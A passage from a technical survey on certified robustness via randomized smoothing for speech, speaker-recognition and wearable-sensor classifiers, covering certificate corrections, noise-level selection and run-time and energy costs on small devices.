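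Sensor rotation is easier to certify than image rotation in one respect, because it mixes the three readings taken at each moment and so requires no interpolation. Rotating a photograph requires interpolation between pixels, and when Fischer and colleagues ignored the resulting error, they found rotations within the stated range that changed the classifier's answer for 14 of 30 CIFAR-10 photographs.

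A guarantee against a shifted start is also possible if the device keeps some readings from before and after the window. If it chooses the start at random with a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds, or five readings in UCI HAR, and rounds to the nearest reading, almost all the random starts fall on 41 windows. The software could classify each window and weight its vote by the probability of that start, which removes the sampling error. If all 41 windows got the same answer, the guarantee would cover shifts of up to about 0.39 seconds. The device would have to wait 0.4 seconds for the later readings.

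The theorem allows these certificates for rotated sensors and shifted starts, but the wearable-sensor studies in the previous sections did not test them. Echo is harder to certify because applying a single echo twice does not produce another single echo. The first application adds a delayed, quieter copy of the sound, and the second also adds a copy with double the delay. A real room produces thousands of overlapping echoes.

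No published certificate seems to cover echo for keyword spotting, so only the ordinary ℓ2 guarantee is available. For speech at a typical recording level, covering a single echo at 10% of the original amplitude requires an ℓ2 radius of about 0.63, which the denoised digit classifier reached on only about three in ten clips.

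## Speaker recognition and speech transcription

Randomized smoothing counts votes across noisy copies of a recording, which is easy when a classifier has twelve possible answers. But a speaker-recognition network outputs a list of numbers describing a voice, and a transcription system can output any sentence. Noisy copies of one recording rarely give exactly the same output, so there may be no majority. Researchers have adapted the proof to both cases. They have also computed certificates for speaker recognition, although the radii are small and the published procedure needs two corrections. For transcription, a 2021 study proved a theorem but certified no recordings.

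### Averaging voice vectors

A speaker-recognition network turns each clip into a vector of length 1 and is trained to give clips of the same person nearby vectors. To enroll a person, the system averages the vectors from a few of their clips and rescales the result to length 1. It then assigns each new clip to the nearest enrolled vector, so the system can add people without retraining.

Korzh, Karimov and colleagues (2025), in *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations*, smooth the vector instead of the answer:

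g(x) = the average of f(x + η), where η ~ N(0, σ²I).

Let c₁ be the enrolled vector nearest to g(x) and c₂ the second nearest. The proof needs a number between 0 and 1 to take the place of the winner's share of the votes. Korzh and colleagues use

s = ½ + g(x)·(c₁ − c₂) / (2‖c₁ − c₂‖).

Putting f(x + η) in place of g(x) gives each noisy copy its own score between 0 and 1, and s is the average of these scores. As with the averaged scores in the previous section, a change δ can't push s below Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) − ‖δ‖/σ). Since s is above one half exactly when g(x) is nearer to c₁ than to c₂, c₁ stays ahead of c₂ for every change smaller than

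R = σΦ⁻¹(s).

These radii are small because s is rarely close to 1. Even if every noisy copy maps to c₁ and the rival's voice is unrelated, with c₂ at right angles to c₁, s is only 0.854 and the radius is 1.05σ. If g(x) has a dot product of 0.7 with the right speaker's vector and 0.3 with the rival's, and the two enrolled vectors have a dot product of 0.3, the radius is 0.44σ. Using more copies barely changes this radius, whereas a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies certifies a radius of 3.81σ.

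The device could still use a vote by finding the nearest enrolled voice for each noisy copy and counting the names. The standard smoothing theorem would then apply, even to newly enrolled people. Korzh and colleagues found larger certified radii when they smoothed over a fixed list of speakers. Counting nearest voices also needs no class probabilities, which is the advantage they claim for their averaging method on voice vectors. Averaging should do better mainly when the noise scatters the votes so widely that no speaker gets half of them.

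### Two corrections to the certificate

The theorem compares the winning voice only with the second-nearest one, but an attacker may reach a different voice first. The score s depends on the winner's lead over a rival divided by the distance between their enrolled vectors. If the lead over the second-nearest voice is 0.10 and the distance is 0.8, the radius is 0.157σ. If the lead over a third voice is 0.11 and the distance is 1.2, the radius is only 0.115σ. The procedure would certify the larger radius, which is wrong for at least one possible network. The error is probably modest in practice if the enrolled voices are all about equally far apart.

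The failure probability is a bigger problem because the procedure estimates the distance to every enrolled voice before computing a radius, and each estimate can fail with probability α. Korzh and colleagues give the overall failure probability as 1 − (1 − α)^(K+1) for K speakers. With their usual settings of α = 0.001 and 1,118 speakers, it is 67%, and with more than 7,300 speakers it is above 99.9%. The guarantee is therefore very weak, although the real failure rate is likely far lower because the estimates are conservative.

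The software can fix both problems by choosing the candidate speaker from a separate, small batch of copies, computing a radius against every rival with α divided by the number of comparisons, and keeping the smallest radius. The only extra network runs are those for the separate batch. With 100,000 copies, the safety margin subtracted from s rises from about 0.006 to 0.009. This method would also prevent some needless abstentions, since the published procedure abstains when it can't distinguish the second-nearest voice from the third.

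Korzh and colleagues say their method can't directly certify speaker verification, where the system accepts or rejects a claimed identity. A small change to the proof covers it, provided the system compares the dot product g(x)·c with a fixed threshold τ. Half of one plus the dot product is again an average of scores between 0 and 1. An impostor with a dot product v below τ therefore stays rejected for every change smaller than

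σ(Φ⁻¹((1 + τ)/2) − Φ⁻¹((1 + v)/2)).

With τ = 0.4 and v = 0.1, this is 0.40σ.

### Certified speakers on VoxCeleb

The experiments use VoxCeleb 1 and 2, which together contain speech from more than 7,300 people. All the test clips come from 118 speakers in VoxCeleb 2, and the other speakers are enrolled as extra voices that the system might confuse with them. Without smoothing, the ECAPA-TDNN network identified 95.0% of clips correctly and the Pyannote network identified 88.3%. Korzh and colleagues varied one setting at a time.

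| Setting | Values | Default | Effect on certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise level σ | 0.005, 0.01, 0.05 | 0.01 | More noise certifies larger changes but lowers accuracy |
| Maximum noisy copies | 20,000, 100,000, 300,000 | 100,000 | Rises with more copies |
| Enrolled speakers | 118, 1,118, over 7,300 | 1,118 | Falls with more speakers |
| Enrollment clips per person | 1, 5, 10 | 5 | Rises, then levels off |
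| Clip length | 3, 5, 7 seconds | 3 seconds | Rises, then levels off |

They present certified accuracy only as curves, which cover radii of a few thousandths at the default noise level. A radius of 0.44σ, or 0.0044, is 68 dB below three seconds of speech at the typical level of 0.05. This is close to the keyword certificates that Park and colleagues obtained with quiet noise, and far below the changes attackers use.

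The gain over *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (2022), an earlier method for images, was marginal because the two methods give similar bounds unless the clip is far from the boundary between classes. The earlier method divides the distance from the smoothed vector to the boundary between two classes by the fastest rate at which the vector can move. In the 0.44σ example, this gives 0.42σ.

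Korzh and colleagues also attacked the models, and both the smoothed and the ordinary network withstood much larger changes than the certificates cover, though the researchers caution that stronger attacks exist. Each certificate holds for one recording, so another clip of the same person may have a smaller radius or none. The certificates don't cover deepfakes, which imitate a voice instead of slightly altering a recording.

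### Loud noise as a defense without a proof

Four years earlier, Joshi, Villalba and colleagues had used up to 40 times as much noise as Korzh's default in *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks...* (2021), but they did not certify anything. Their system identified 40 speakers in LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks. It ran the network on a single noisy copy of each recording because more copies did not improve the results.

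The attacks had an ℓ∞ limit, which capped the change to any single value. The table shows accuracy under an iterative attack by someone with full knowledge of the network.

| Network | Noise level σ | No attack | ℓ∞ limit 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not trained on Gaussian noise | 0 | 100.0% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | 0.01 | 100.0% | 99.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| | 0.1 | 98.0% | 97.5% | 90.3% | 2.5% |
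| | 0.2 | 87.3% | 85.3% | 82.2% | 9.5% |
| Trained on Gaussian noise | 0 | 99.4% | 17.2% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| | 0.2 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 97.7% | 18.9% |
| | 0.4 | 92.5% | 93.1% | 91.9% | 44.8% |

Noise of 0.2 is about 12 dB louder than typical speech, yet the noise-trained network lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. Joshi and colleagues found that the noise level had to be roughly ten times the ℓ∞ limit to protect the system. But against a weaker one-step attack with a limit of 0.1, noise of 0.2 lowered the noise-trained network's accuracy from 94.8% to 64.4%, perhaps because the two disturbances masked the voice.

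The smoothing theorem also gives a guarantee against the smallest attack in the table, although Joshi and colleagues describe smoothing as certifiable only for ℓ2 changes. The test clips average a little under four seconds, or about 60,000 values, so changing each value by 0.001 is an ℓ2 change of 0.245, or 1.22σ at σ = 0.2. A network that labels 98% of noisy copies correctly must still label at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.98) − 1.22), or about 80%, correctly after any such change. At a limit of 0.01, the ℓ2 change is 12σ and the bound falls to zero, so the 97.7% at that limit is purely a test result.

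A stronger attack might lower this accuracy. Joshi and colleagues also passed the noisy clip through a vocoder, a network that rebuilds a waveform from its mel spectrogram. With noise and the vocoder together, accuracy was 95% to 97% under the usual iterative attack at perturbation limits of 0.001 and 0.01, but 70% to 78% when the attack ran for 50 or 100 steps. The vocoder added little security. When the attacker could compute gradients through it, accuracy at a limit of 0.01 was 0.8% with the vocoder alone and 86.7% with noise added before it, compared with 97.7% for noise alone.

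Noise harmed verification much more than identification. Verification is usually measured by the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally likely. On VoxCeleb 1, noise of 0.1 followed by the vocoder raised this rate from 2.2% to 21.3% on unaltered speech, while the vocoder alone raised it only to 3.1%. Korzh and colleagues used quieter noise of 0.01, which raised the rate for ECAPA-TDNN from 0.34% to 0.89%. Telling 40 known people apart is easier than deciding whether two clips come from the same unknown person, so the accuracies in the table are a poor guide to how well a voice lock would work.

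*A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) examines how well defenders can remove adversarial perturbations when they know different amounts about the attack. It finds that even a defender who knows nothing about the attack can reduce its effect on speaker recognition.

### Voting on words instead of sentences

In transcription, a vote on whole sentences fails almost at once. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, report that 100 noisy copies of a recording typically gave 100 different transcripts. They vote on words instead:

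1. Make 16 copies of the recording with fresh Gaussian noise.
2. If the recognizer was not trained on such noise, reduce it with a standard speech-enhancement filter.
3. Transcribe each copy.
4. Line the transcripts up, using the words and the times at which they occur.
5. At each position, keep the most frequent word, or no word if most transcripts have none there.

Suppose three copies are transcribed as "turn the light off", "turn a light off" and "turn the lights off". All three differ, so no sentence has a majority, but voting on each word gives "turn the light off". The method of aligning the transcripts and voting comes from ROVER, a 1997 program for combining the outputs of different recognizers.

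The usual measure is the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken. On LibriSpeech, the recognizer DeepSpeech2 had a rate of 9.7% without noise. Using one noisy copy at σ = 0.02 raised it to 63%, and a vote on whole sentences from 100 copies gave 69%. The word vote lowered it to 50%, or 26% with the filter. Training on noise cut the rate more, to 16% with a single copy and 12% with the word vote.

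The next table shows word error rates for the first 100 test recordings. In the middle columns, an attacker tries to cause as many errors as possible with a change 35, 25 or 15 dB below the speech. The last column shows how far below the speech the change was in a different attack, which makes the system output a sentence of the attacker's choice.

| Defense | σ | No attack | 35 dB | 25 dB | 15 dB | Chosen sentence |
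|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8% | 63% | 100% | 100% | 27 dB |
| MP3 compression | 0 | 9% | 59% | 79% | 100% | 16 dB |
| Noise training and word vote | 0.01 | 9% | 31% | 59% | 100% | 14 dB |
| | 0.02 | 14% | 34% | 60% | 100% | 8 dB |
| Filter and word vote | 0.01 | 20% | 34% | 60% | 92% | 10 dB |
| | 0.02 | 36% | 40% | 56% | 83% | 5 dB |

Olivier and Raj overstate their results when they call their strongest defense robust to all attacks with inaudible noise. In attacks meant only to cause errors, a change 25 dB below the speech made the defended systems get more than half the words wrong, though by the paper's own standard people would hardly notice it. The claim is fair for attacks meant to produce a chosen sentence, since a change 8 dB below the speech is easy to hear.

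The word vote helped mainly on unaltered speech. At σ = 0.02, a noise-trained recognizer using one copy had an error rate of 19% without an attack and 64% under the 25 dB attack. The vote lowered these rates to 14% and 60%. At σ = 0.01, it made almost no difference under attack. Most of the protection came from adding noise and training the recognizer on it.

### What the sentence theorem proves

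Olivier and Raj prove a guarantee by turning transcription into a yes-or-no question. They fix a sentence s and ask whether the transcript of a noisy copy of the audio has a word error rate below k relative to s. If the answer is yes with probability p above one half, the theorem of Cohen and colleagues implies that, for every change to the audio smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p), more than half of the noisy transcripts still have a word error rate below k relative to s.

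The guarantee applies to individual noisy transcripts but not to the result of the word vote. Suppose that after an attack, 51% of the transcripts have one word in ten wrong, with the errors spread evenly across positions, and the other 49% all contain the attacker's sentence, which differs from the correct one at every position. Each correct word then gets about 46% of the votes, and each of the attacker's words gets 49%. The vote therefore returns the attacker's whole sentence, even though most transcripts are 90% correct.

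Choosing the output differently would close this gap. Olivier and Raj mention Center Smoothing, a general method for outputs that have a distance between them. It looks for an output that has at least half of the noisy outputs within the smallest possible distance. If more than half of the noisy transcripts lie within three word edits of s after an attack, the device's new choice also has at least half within three edits. The two groups must share a transcript, so the new choice is at most six edits from s.

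Olivier and Raj did not compute any certificates, because each would have taken tens of thousands of transcriptions on their single graphics card. The error rates in the tables are therefore empirical. Even the best certificate would have covered only small changes. For ten seconds of typical speech at σ = 0.02, a unanimous result from 10,000 noisy copies certifies the output against changes at least 50 dB below the speech, while the chosen-sentence attack on the undefended recognizer needed a change 27 dB below it.

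The 2021 error rates are also out of date as a measure of how much noise degrades transcription. At σ = 0.02, the noise was 7 to 11 dB below the speech for most recordings, and DeepSpeech2 transcribed the noisy speech poorly. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) finds that Gaussian noise 10 dB below the speech has little effect on the overall word error rate of the recognizers it tests. A current recognizer could therefore probably serve as the base for smoothing at that noise level without a filter or special training, though each certificate would still take thousands of transcriptions.

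## Choosing the noise level, and what it costs in clean accuracy

Researchers choose the noise level before they certify a classifier, and their choices vary widely. On Speech Commands recordings, they have used both σ = 0.0025 and σ = 1.0, and clean accuracy ranged from 93% down to 8%. These σ values are not directly comparable, because the studies also differ in clip volume, number of noisy copies and reported radii. Dividing each σ by the size of the signal makes them comparable and reveals a wide range of noise levels at which nobody has certified a keyword classifier, although the most useful settings probably lie in that range.

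### The studies on one scale

In the table, a relative noise of 1 means that the noise has the same root-mean-square (RMS) level as the signal. The keyword rows come from Park and colleagues, the digit rows from the denoised classifier in *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, the gesture rows from the plain convolutional network in *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble*, and the stream rows from Kumar and colleagues. A dagger marks figures calculated from the published settings, and all other figures are taken directly from the studies.

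| Task | σ | Relative noise | Values | Copies | Clean accuracy | Radius | Certified accuracy at that radius | Certified SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 0.0025 | 0.0025† | 16,000 | 10,000 | 92.25% | 0.008 | 42–92%† | 84 dB |
| Keywords | 0.02 | 0.02† | 16,000 | 10,000 | 92.10% | 0.064 | 42–92%† | 66 dB |
| Digits | 0.5 | 10† | 16,000 | 100,000 | 45% | 0.25 | 40% | 28 dB† |
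| Digits | 0.5 | 10† | 16,000 | 100,000 | 45% | 1.0 | 21% | 16 dB† |
| Digits | 1.0 | 20† | 16,000 | 100,000 | 27% | 1.0 | 12% | 16 dB† |
| Gestures (CricketX) | 0.1 | 0.1† | 300 | 1,000 | 82.3% | 0.2 | 45–82%† | 39 dB† |
| Gestures (CricketX) | 0.8 | 0.8† | 300 | 1,000 | 82.3% | 1.0 | 29–82%† | 25 dB† |
| Keyword stream | 0.1 | 4† | 4,000 per item | 1 | curve only | 0.025† | clean minus 20 points† | 36 dB† |
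| Keyword stream | 0.8 | 32† | 4,000 per item | 1 | curve only | 0.20† | clean minus 20 points† | 18 dB† |
| Activity stream | 4 | 4† | 1,500 per item | 1 | curve only | 1.0† | clean minus 20 points† | 32 dB† |
| Activity stream | 10 | 10† | 1,500 per item | 1 | curve only | 2.5† | clean minus 20 points† | 24 dB† |

The calculations assume a typical speech level of 0.05 for the digits and a variance of 1 for the gestures. For the keyword stream, the assumed speech level is 0.025 because its values run from 0 to 1 instead of −1 to 1, which halves every amplitude. If the digits were twice as loud as assumed, their relative noise would halve and their certified SNR would be 6 dB weaker. For the streams, the radius is the average change per item that can lower accuracy by at most 20 points.

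The ranges are wide because the keyword study gives only a median radius and the gesture study only an average. For gestures at σ = 0.8, the average radius is 1.463 and the largest possible is about 1.98, so at least 47% of the radii must be 1.0 or larger. Up to 17.7% of the gestures may have a radius that large but a wrong label, which leaves at least 29% with a correct label and a radius of 1.0 or larger.

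### Why one dataset has both σ = 0.0025 and σ = 0.5

These noise levels differ by a factor of 200 as raw numbers, but by a factor of about 4,000 (72 dB) relative to the speech, because Park and colleagues first raised their clips to an RMS level of 1, about 20 times the typical level.

The studies also had different aims. Park and colleagues compared preprocessing steps and stopped raising the noise before keyword accuracy fell. Wu and colleagues followed an image study, but noise that is moderate for a photograph drowns out speech.

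Neither noise level shows how large a change a keyword spotter can withstand. With the quiet noise, at least half the radii are at the sampling ceiling, so a larger σ would have certified larger radii. With the loud noise, the classifier fails on most digits even without an attack. The limit lies between relative noise of 0.02 and 10, a range of 54 dB.

Wu and colleagues' attack experiments provide some evidence about this gap, though they used much quieter noise and a single run per clip. Clean accuracy on the digits fell from 100% with one diffusion step to 97% with three and 96% with five. Five steps correspond to noise with σ = 0.039, about 2 dB quieter than typical speech.

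These accuracies imply a certificate that the study did not calculate. The expected accuracy of a single random run is the share of noisy copies classified correctly, averaged over all clips. With five steps, that average is 96%. To certify a radius of 1σ with 10,000 copies, the correct label needs about 85.3% of the votes, so the classifier must mislabel at least 14.7% of the copies of any clip that falls short. If more than 27% of clips fell short, the average error would exceed 4%. At least 73% of the digits should therefore have a certified radius of 1σ, which is 0.039, or 44 dB below the speech.

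That guarantee would be about 22 dB stronger than the best one for keywords with quiet noise, but clean accuracy would be roughly four points lower. It would still be too weak to cover published attacks that use changes 27 to 32 dB below the speech. The estimate is rough because the 96% probably comes from about 100 clips. If the true average were 92%, the certified share could be as low as 46%.

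How much accuracy is lost to such noise depends on the classifier and the words. With three steps, five classifiers lost between zero and four points on the digits. On a Qualcomm dataset with four keywords, even two steps lowered accuracy from 100% to 91%.

### Long recordings and lower sampling rates

The gesture classifier kept its accuracy with noise almost as strong as the signal, and its certified changes are far larger than those for keywords. Part of the difference is simply the number of values. If a vote certifies a radius of kσ, the radius as a fraction of the signal's norm is

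R/‖x‖ = k · (σ/RMS) / √d.

At equal relative noise and an equal vote, the relative radius shrinks as 1/√d. A gesture has 300 values and a one-second clip has 16,000, so the clip's relative radius is 7.3 times (17 dB) smaller. For example, with relative noise of 0.8 and a radius of 1.25σ, the radius is 5.8% of the gesture's norm but only 0.8% of the clip's. To match the gesture's relative radius with the same vote, the clip would need noise 15 dB louder than the speech.

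The same effect complicates comparisons between motion sensors. *HARENA* (Burzer, King and colleagues, 2026) compiles 29 activity datasets, most of them sampled at 20 to 250 readings a second. A three-second window has 60 readings per channel at the lower rate and 750 at the higher, a difference of 11 dB at equal relative noise.

A network that has not learned to average neighboring samples may gain up to 3 dB from each halving of the sampling rate, because the downsampling filter averages them instead. If the network already averages neighboring samples, lowering the rate gains almost nothing.

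Downsampling does extend the guarantee in another way. Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, reduce an input x to p numbers, Uᵀx, where the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1. They add noise to those p numbers, rebuild the input and classify it. If the vote certifies a radius R, the guarantee covers every change δ with

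‖Uᵀδ‖ ≤ R.

A change along a discarded direction does not affect the classifier's answer, however large the change is. For example, if a keyword spotter keeps only frequencies below 4,000 Hz, its answer would stay the same even if an attacker added a 6,000 Hz whistle as loud as the microphone can record without clipping.

The guarantee is no larger for changes below 4,000 Hz. Gaussian noise on the full waveform becomes Gaussian noise with the same σ on the p numbers, so the votes and R are the same whether the noise is added to the waveform or to the p numbers. An attacker who knows about the filter will put the whole change in the band that the device keeps.

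Pfrommer and colleagues report increasing the volume of the certified region by many orders of magnitude on two image datasets. Volume exaggerates progress in high dimensions. For a 16,000-value clip, increasing the radius of the certified ball by 1% multiplies its volume by about 10⁶⁹.

The filter also removes information. Sounds such as "s" and "f" have much of their energy at high frequencies, so before adopting the lower rate, a designer should check which words the network confuses at that rate.

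### Working back from the change to be withstood

A designer can choose the noise level based on the attack the classifier must withstand. For example, a one-second clip of typical speech has a norm of 6.3, so a keyword spotter that must withstand changes 30 dB below that level needs a certified radius of 0.2. At each noise level, the top class must then win a certain share of the votes to certify this radius.

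| Noise level σ | Noise relative to speech | Votes needed out of 10,000 for a radius of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | equally loud | impossible |
| 0.1 | 6 dB louder | about 9,820 |
| 0.2 | 12 dB louder | about 8,530 |
| 0.4 | 18 dB louder | about 7,060 |
| 0.8 | 24 dB louder | about 6,140 |

Louder noise lowers the share of votes needed to certify a given radius, but it also makes the correct word win fewer votes. If the boundary between two words were a flat plane at distance D from the clip, these effects would cancel. The correct word would win a share Φ(D/σ) of the noisy copies, and the radius would be σΦ⁻¹(Φ(D/σ)) = D at every noise level. The noise level would then matter only because the number of copies is limited. With 10,000 copies, σ would have to be at least D/3.2 to certify a radius of about D. Real boundaries curve, and real networks recognize words less reliably in loud noise,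 so the best noise level has to be found by testing.

Results on photographs suggest a starting value for σ. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Cohen and colleagues, and for the fixed noise levels tested in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, the best σ at each nonzero radius was between about a third of that radius and the radius itself. A designer who needs a radius of 0.2 might therefore try σ = 0.1 first, then lower and higher values. By this rule, the digit study's σ = 0.5 suits radii from 0.5 to 1.5 and is too high for a radius of 0.25.

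The comparison should use certified accuracy at the required radius. At σ = 0.5, the digit classifier trained on noise had a clean accuracy of 49%, four points higher than the denoised one, but at a radius of 1.0 the denoised classifier led by 21% to 14%. Clean accuracy can also fail to distinguish between noise levels, as it did for the gestures at σ = 0.1 and σ = 0.8.

The distribution of votes shows whether to use more noisy copies or a higher noise level σ. If most votes are unanimous, as with the quiet keywords, σ is too low. Doubling σ doubles the certified radius as long as the votes stay unanimous. Doubling the radius at a fixed σ would take nearly 90 billion copies instead of 10,000.

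Extra copies help when votes are almost unanimous and louder noise would reduce accuracy too much. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 copies then enlarges the radius by up to 19%. When the votes are far from unanimous, neither extra copies nor louder noise helps much, and the designer needs a base classifier that is more robust to noise. On gestures at σ = 1.6, the average radius was only 1.3σ, about the radius for a clip whose top class gets 90% of the votes, and even an unlimited number of copies would hardly increase it.

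### Training noise and certification noise

The noise used in training does not have to match the noise used for certification. A mismatch can lower accuracy and shrink the certified radii, but it doesn't invalidate the certificates.

Training on noise raises accuracy substantially when the noise is loud. On digits, it raised clean accuracy from 30% to 49% at σ = 0.5 and from 8% to 18% at σ = 1.0. In the speaker-identification experiments of the previous section, it raised accuracy from 87.3% to 98.0% at σ = 0.2, but lowered accuracy on recordings without noise by 0.6 points.

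With quiet noise, the match matters less. Park and colleagues' keyword accuracy hardly moved even when they certified with four times the training noise.

The gesture and streaming studies trained a separate network for each noise level. This allows each σ to be compared using a network suited to it, but a product that uses one of these networks needs a new one trained and installed if it later requires a larger radius. A diffusion denoiser takes the noise level as an input, so the same denoiser and classifier can run at any σ by changing only the step number.

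### A different noise level for each input

Some inputs stay recognizable in loud noise and others do not, so a single σ is a compromise. Choosing σ separately for each input can invalidate the proof, because the theorem assumes that noisy copies of the original and altered inputs have the same spread. If σ depends on the input, an attacker may be able to change σ by altering the input.

Suppose a device sets σ in proportion to the loudness of the clip. An attacker who makes a clip 1% louder also makes the noise 1% stronger. Noisy copies of a 16,000-value clip lie about 126σ from it on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.7σ. The extra 1% increases the average distance by 1.3σ, almost twice the standard deviation. A network could therefore often distinguish noisy copies of the original clip from those of the louder one by the noise alone, and the worst-case network in the proof would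 do so.

Scaling every clip to the same volume before adding a fixed amount of noise avoids the problem. The noise is still proportional to the original loudness, but the copies that reach the network always have the same spread. Park and colleagues use this method in their volume step.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing*, by three researchers at ETH Zürich, gives a general solution. Their proof uses the fact that, at a fixed σ, moving the input by a distance r can lower σΦ⁻¹(p_A) by at most r. For this argument, σ has to be constant only inside the certified ball. The researchers also checked their proofs by computer in Lean.

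The method uses two smoothed classifiers:

1. A noise selector votes on which of a few levels to use, such as 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0. It runs at a fixed noise level at least as high as the largest option, and its vote certifies a radius R_σ within which the choice stays the same.
2. An ordinary smoothed classifier labels the input at the chosen level and certifies a radius R_c.
3. The final radius is the smaller of R_σ and R_c, and the failure probabilities of the two steps add up.

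Splitting the usual failure probability of 0.001 between the steps barely reduces the radius, which fell from 2.2900 to 2.2877 in one example with 100,000 copies. To train the selector, the researchers certified each training photograph at every level with only 100 copies and recorded which level gave the largest radius. Certification took 22.6 seconds per photograph, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing.

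At radii from 0.5 to 1.0, the method certified 16% to 20% more CIFAR-10 photographs than the best earlier method for per-input noise. It compares less favorably with fixed noise. The table gives certified accuracy in percent.

| Radius | Fixed σ = 0.25 | Fixed σ = 0.5 | Fixed σ = 1.0 | Noise chosen per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.6 | 73.5 | 48.0 | 70.5 |
| 0.5 | 57.0 | 49.5 | 32.2 | 45.3 |
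| 0.75 | 35.3 | 38.2 | 25.2 | 34.2 |
| 1.25 | 0 | 19.5 | 14.5 | 17.8 |
| 1.75 | 0 | 0 | 7.3 | 8.8 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 4.9 | 6.7 |

Fixed noise of 0.5 did better than the per-input system at all four radii up to 1.25, even though the per-input system's classifier was fine-tuned for its noise. On ImageNet, one of the two fixed levels beat the per-input system at every radius the study lists, though by only 0.4 points at a radius of 0. Choosing noise per input makes sense for a system that must give both small and large guarantees. If the designer knows the required radius, a fixed σ is simpler and, on this evidence, usually more accurate.

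The experiments used only photographs, and no one seems to have tested the method on sound or sensor data. Speech would be difficult because the selector has to work at the highest noise level. On spoken digits at σ = 1.0, the best smoothed classifier was only 27% accurate, and a selector might do no better. Motion data look more promising because an activity classifier could use more noise for lying down, which shifts the average readings, and less for distinguishing walking on stairs from walking on level ground.

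### Undefended accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Of the studies in the table, only the digit study gives accuracy figures with and without smoothing. Its main classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 45% at σ = 0.5. Kumar and colleagues show the accuracy of undefended networks beside their guarantees, but only as curves. The gesture researchers also trained networks without noise, but their results table starts at σ = 0.1.

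Undefended keyword spotting has improved since Warden's example network scored 88.2% on the twelve-answer test in 2018. The transformer that Bhattacharya and colleagues attacked in 2026 scored 98.37% on all 35 words. Park and colleagues' best smoothed accuracy is about six points lower, but they used a different network and a different test, so the gap does not measure how much smoothing lowers accuracy. A direct test would compare the transformer's accuracy with and without smoothing.

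In activity recognition, undefended accuracy depends heavily on how researchers divide the data. Older studies often split windows at random, so the same person, and sometimes the same readings, appeared in both training and test data. According to Burzer and colleagues, avoiding this overlap lowers accuracy by ten points on average. Their benchmark, which includes UCI HAR, tests 16 neural networks only on people absent from training. Across its datasets, performance dropped by a median of 15 points on these people.

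That drop is larger than the one moderate noise caused on the gestures, where raising σ from 0.1 to 1.6 lowered accuracy by about four points. Smoothed activity classifiers therefore need testing on new people too. A certificate still holds for a new user's recording, but the certified prediction may be wrong.

The choice of network matters less. The oldest deep network in the benchmark, a convolutional design from 2015, had the best average score, and eight networks were within 2.5 points of it. A designer could choose whichever of these best classifies noisy windows and lose little undefended accuracy.

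## Cost, attacker access and exact verification on phones, speakers and watches

Researchers certify classifiers on powerful graphics cards, but keyword spotters and activity classifiers often run on cheap processors with small batteries. On such processors, a vote over 10,000 noisy copies of the input takes between 20 seconds and several hours. A manufacturer can keep much of the guarantee by certifying in the laboratory and using far fewer copies on the device. How useful that guarantee is depends on whether attackers keep their changes as small as the theorem requires.

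### Run times on small processors

Keyword-spotting networks can be tiny. *End-to-End Efficiency in Keyword Spotting* (Bartoli, Bondini and colleagues, 2025) describes one with 14,400 parameters that reaches an F1-score of 92.4% on ten command words. It also reports the time and energy used by the whole process, including converting sound into features. A smoothed classifier that adds noise to the waveform has to repeat that conversion for every noisy copy. *Edge Impulse* (2022), which describes a platform for putting models on small devices, reports that the conversion took 139 of the 462 milliseconds for a keyword decision on an Arduino Nano 33 BLE Sense, and about half of the 618 milliseconds on another board.

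The next table shows published run times multiplied by the number of copies. The 12-millisecond keyword figure comes from *Hello Edge* (2017) and the other two from *Edge Impulse*. Burzer and colleagues measured the activity models on two-second UCI HAR windows, using a Nordic nRF5340 microcontroller and a Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra phone.

| Task, model and processor | One run | 1,000 copies | 10,000 copies | 100,000 copies |
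|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords, Cortex-M7 | 12 ms | 12 s | 2 min | 20 min |
| Keywords, Arduino Nano | 462 ms | 7.7 min | 77 min | 12.8 h |
| Keywords, Raspberry Pi Pico | 1,709 ms | 28 min | 4.7 h | 47 h |
| Activities, random forest, nRF5340 | 2 ms | 2 s | 20 s | 3.3 min |
| Activities, LITEWAY-Light, nRF5340 | 87 ms | 87 s | 14.5 min | 2.4 h |
| Activities, CNN-HAR, nRF5340 | 2,230 ms | 37 min | 6.2 h | 62 h |
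| Activities, LITEWAY-Light, phone | 1 ms | 1 s | 10 s | 1.7 min |

In the activity benchmark, a new window arrives every second. Only the phone comes close to keeping up, and only with 1,000 copies. The phone could go faster by running several copies in parallel, because they are independent.

The choice of base classifier matters far more here than for a single run. LITEWAY-Light and the much slower CNN-HAR both score 95.4% F1 on new people in UCI HAR, while the random forest, a set of decision trees that use summary statistics, scores 84.4%. Nobody seems to have tested how smoothing noise affects these three models.

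Rounding a network's numbers to 8 bits also saves time. On the Arduino, it cut the network's run time from 2,866 to 323 milliseconds. The certificate stays valid as long as the votes come from the rounded network.

Energy is also a limit. The nRF5340 draws 25 to 30 milliwatts while running a model, so one LITEWAY-Light run uses about 2.4 millijoules, and a decision that takes 10,000 runs uses about 24 joules. A 200 mAh lithium battery holds roughly 2,660 joules, enough for about 110 such decisions. At one run per second, the same battery could power the model for 13 days.

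### Certifying in the laboratory

Researchers compute a published certified accuracy once, on a labeled test set, and the device does not have to repeat that work. If 40% of test clips are classified correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.25, roughly 40% of new clips from the same source should be too, even if nobody computes their radii.

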